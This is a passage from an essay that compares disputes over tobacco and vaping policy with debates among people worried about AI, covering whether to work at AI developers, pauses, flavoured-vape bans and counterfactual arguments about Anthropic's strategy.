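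Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks nobody should work for these companies. A reader who took no side said her advice assumes that people underestimate how far money, power and prestige will change their beliefs, and overestimate how much they will change anyone else's. Another reader thought the advice was overstated and probably harmful.

The two sides agree about some of the dangers. 80,000 Hours warns that new employees may come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do, and that high pay makes it hard to leave. It also points out that until May 2024 OpenAI used financial pressure to get departing employees to promise not to criticise it. Elmore's advice protects against these dangers more reliably, but it would leave the companies' newest models to people who worry less.

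The career of the tobacco scientist Matthew Holman shows how hard it is to tell who is right. He spent 20 years at the FDA before joining Philip Morris International in 2022. Several months later he said of his new colleagues, "These people are just as committed to public health as I am." His own testimony isn't enough to tell whether he learned something true that his critics refused to see or changed in the way Elmore would predict.

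The neutral reader sensibly suggested that people announce before they join what would make them leave. They could also live well below their salary and keep friends outside the company.

The tobacco dispute is a reason for people worried about AI not to treat every contact with a company as betrayal. Avoiding contact would hamper them more than it hampered health workers. A pharmacist can recommend a vape without dealing with a cigarette company, but outsiders can study an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them. Independent evaluators partly solve this problem, because they can get access without owning shares in the company.

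Compromise may be harder to find over AI, though. Warner and Douglas could offer something to both sides because shops can sell vapes to adult smokers and refuse teenagers. Superintelligence would expose everyone to its risks, including people who don't want it built. A compromise over AI would have to be about how long developers wait and what they must prove, as a conditional pause is. The two camps might reach one if, as Manheim thought, they mostly disagree about predictions. They could at least say in advance what evidence would change their minds.

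### Compared with what?

Five American states have banned flavoured vapes to protect teenagers, and bans now cover nearly 40% of the country. Newsday reports that several studies link the bans to higher cigarette sales. Whether a ban looks good depends on whether it is compared with a world in which more teenagers vape or one in which more adults have stopped smoking.

In the earlier invented example, nine new vapers cancelled the gain from one smoker who switched. By that ratio, a ban saves lives only if it keeps more than nine people off nicotine altogether for each vaper it sends back to cigarettes. A health minister who counts only the teenagers will miss the vapers who return to smoking.

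Policies on AI can also look better or worse depending on the alternative.

| Policy | Alternative that makes it look good | Alternative that makes it look bad |
|---|---|---|
| Sell vapes to adult smokers | They go on smoking | They give up nicotine |
| Ban flavoured vapes | More teenagers start vaping | Fewer vapers go back to cigarettes |
| Keep a careful developer at the frontier | Less careful developers race without it | It stays a step behind, or every developer stops |
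| Pause training in one country | Every country trains at full speed | That country keeps a lead that it uses for safety work |

Amodei says that Anthropic reduces the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". That is a fair comparison for someone deciding whether to found a company, but Anthropic has other options now. Amodei concedes that his Race to the Top would still work, though less powerfully, if Anthropic were not the leader. Mowshowitz uses this concession to argue that if Anthropic can encourage good practices from second place, it has little reason to speed everyone up by staying in front.

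Campaigners for a pause must also say what they are comparing it with. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, researchers can do far more with an extra year now. His point is good for laboratory work, but governments could have spent 2023 setting up inspections and negotiating with China, neither of which required a better model.

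In tobacco, researchers can try to estimate what would have happened without a policy by comparing cigarette sales in states with and without flavour bans, though some smokers shop across the border. Nobody can observe the years since 2021 without Anthropic, and its rivals might have behaved differently if it had stayed out of the field. The best available evidence is how other developers respond when one of them holds back. It is not yet clear whether Anthropic's delay will lead OpenAI or Google to postpone a model, and even their response to that delay would reveal little about how they would respond to a halt of several years.
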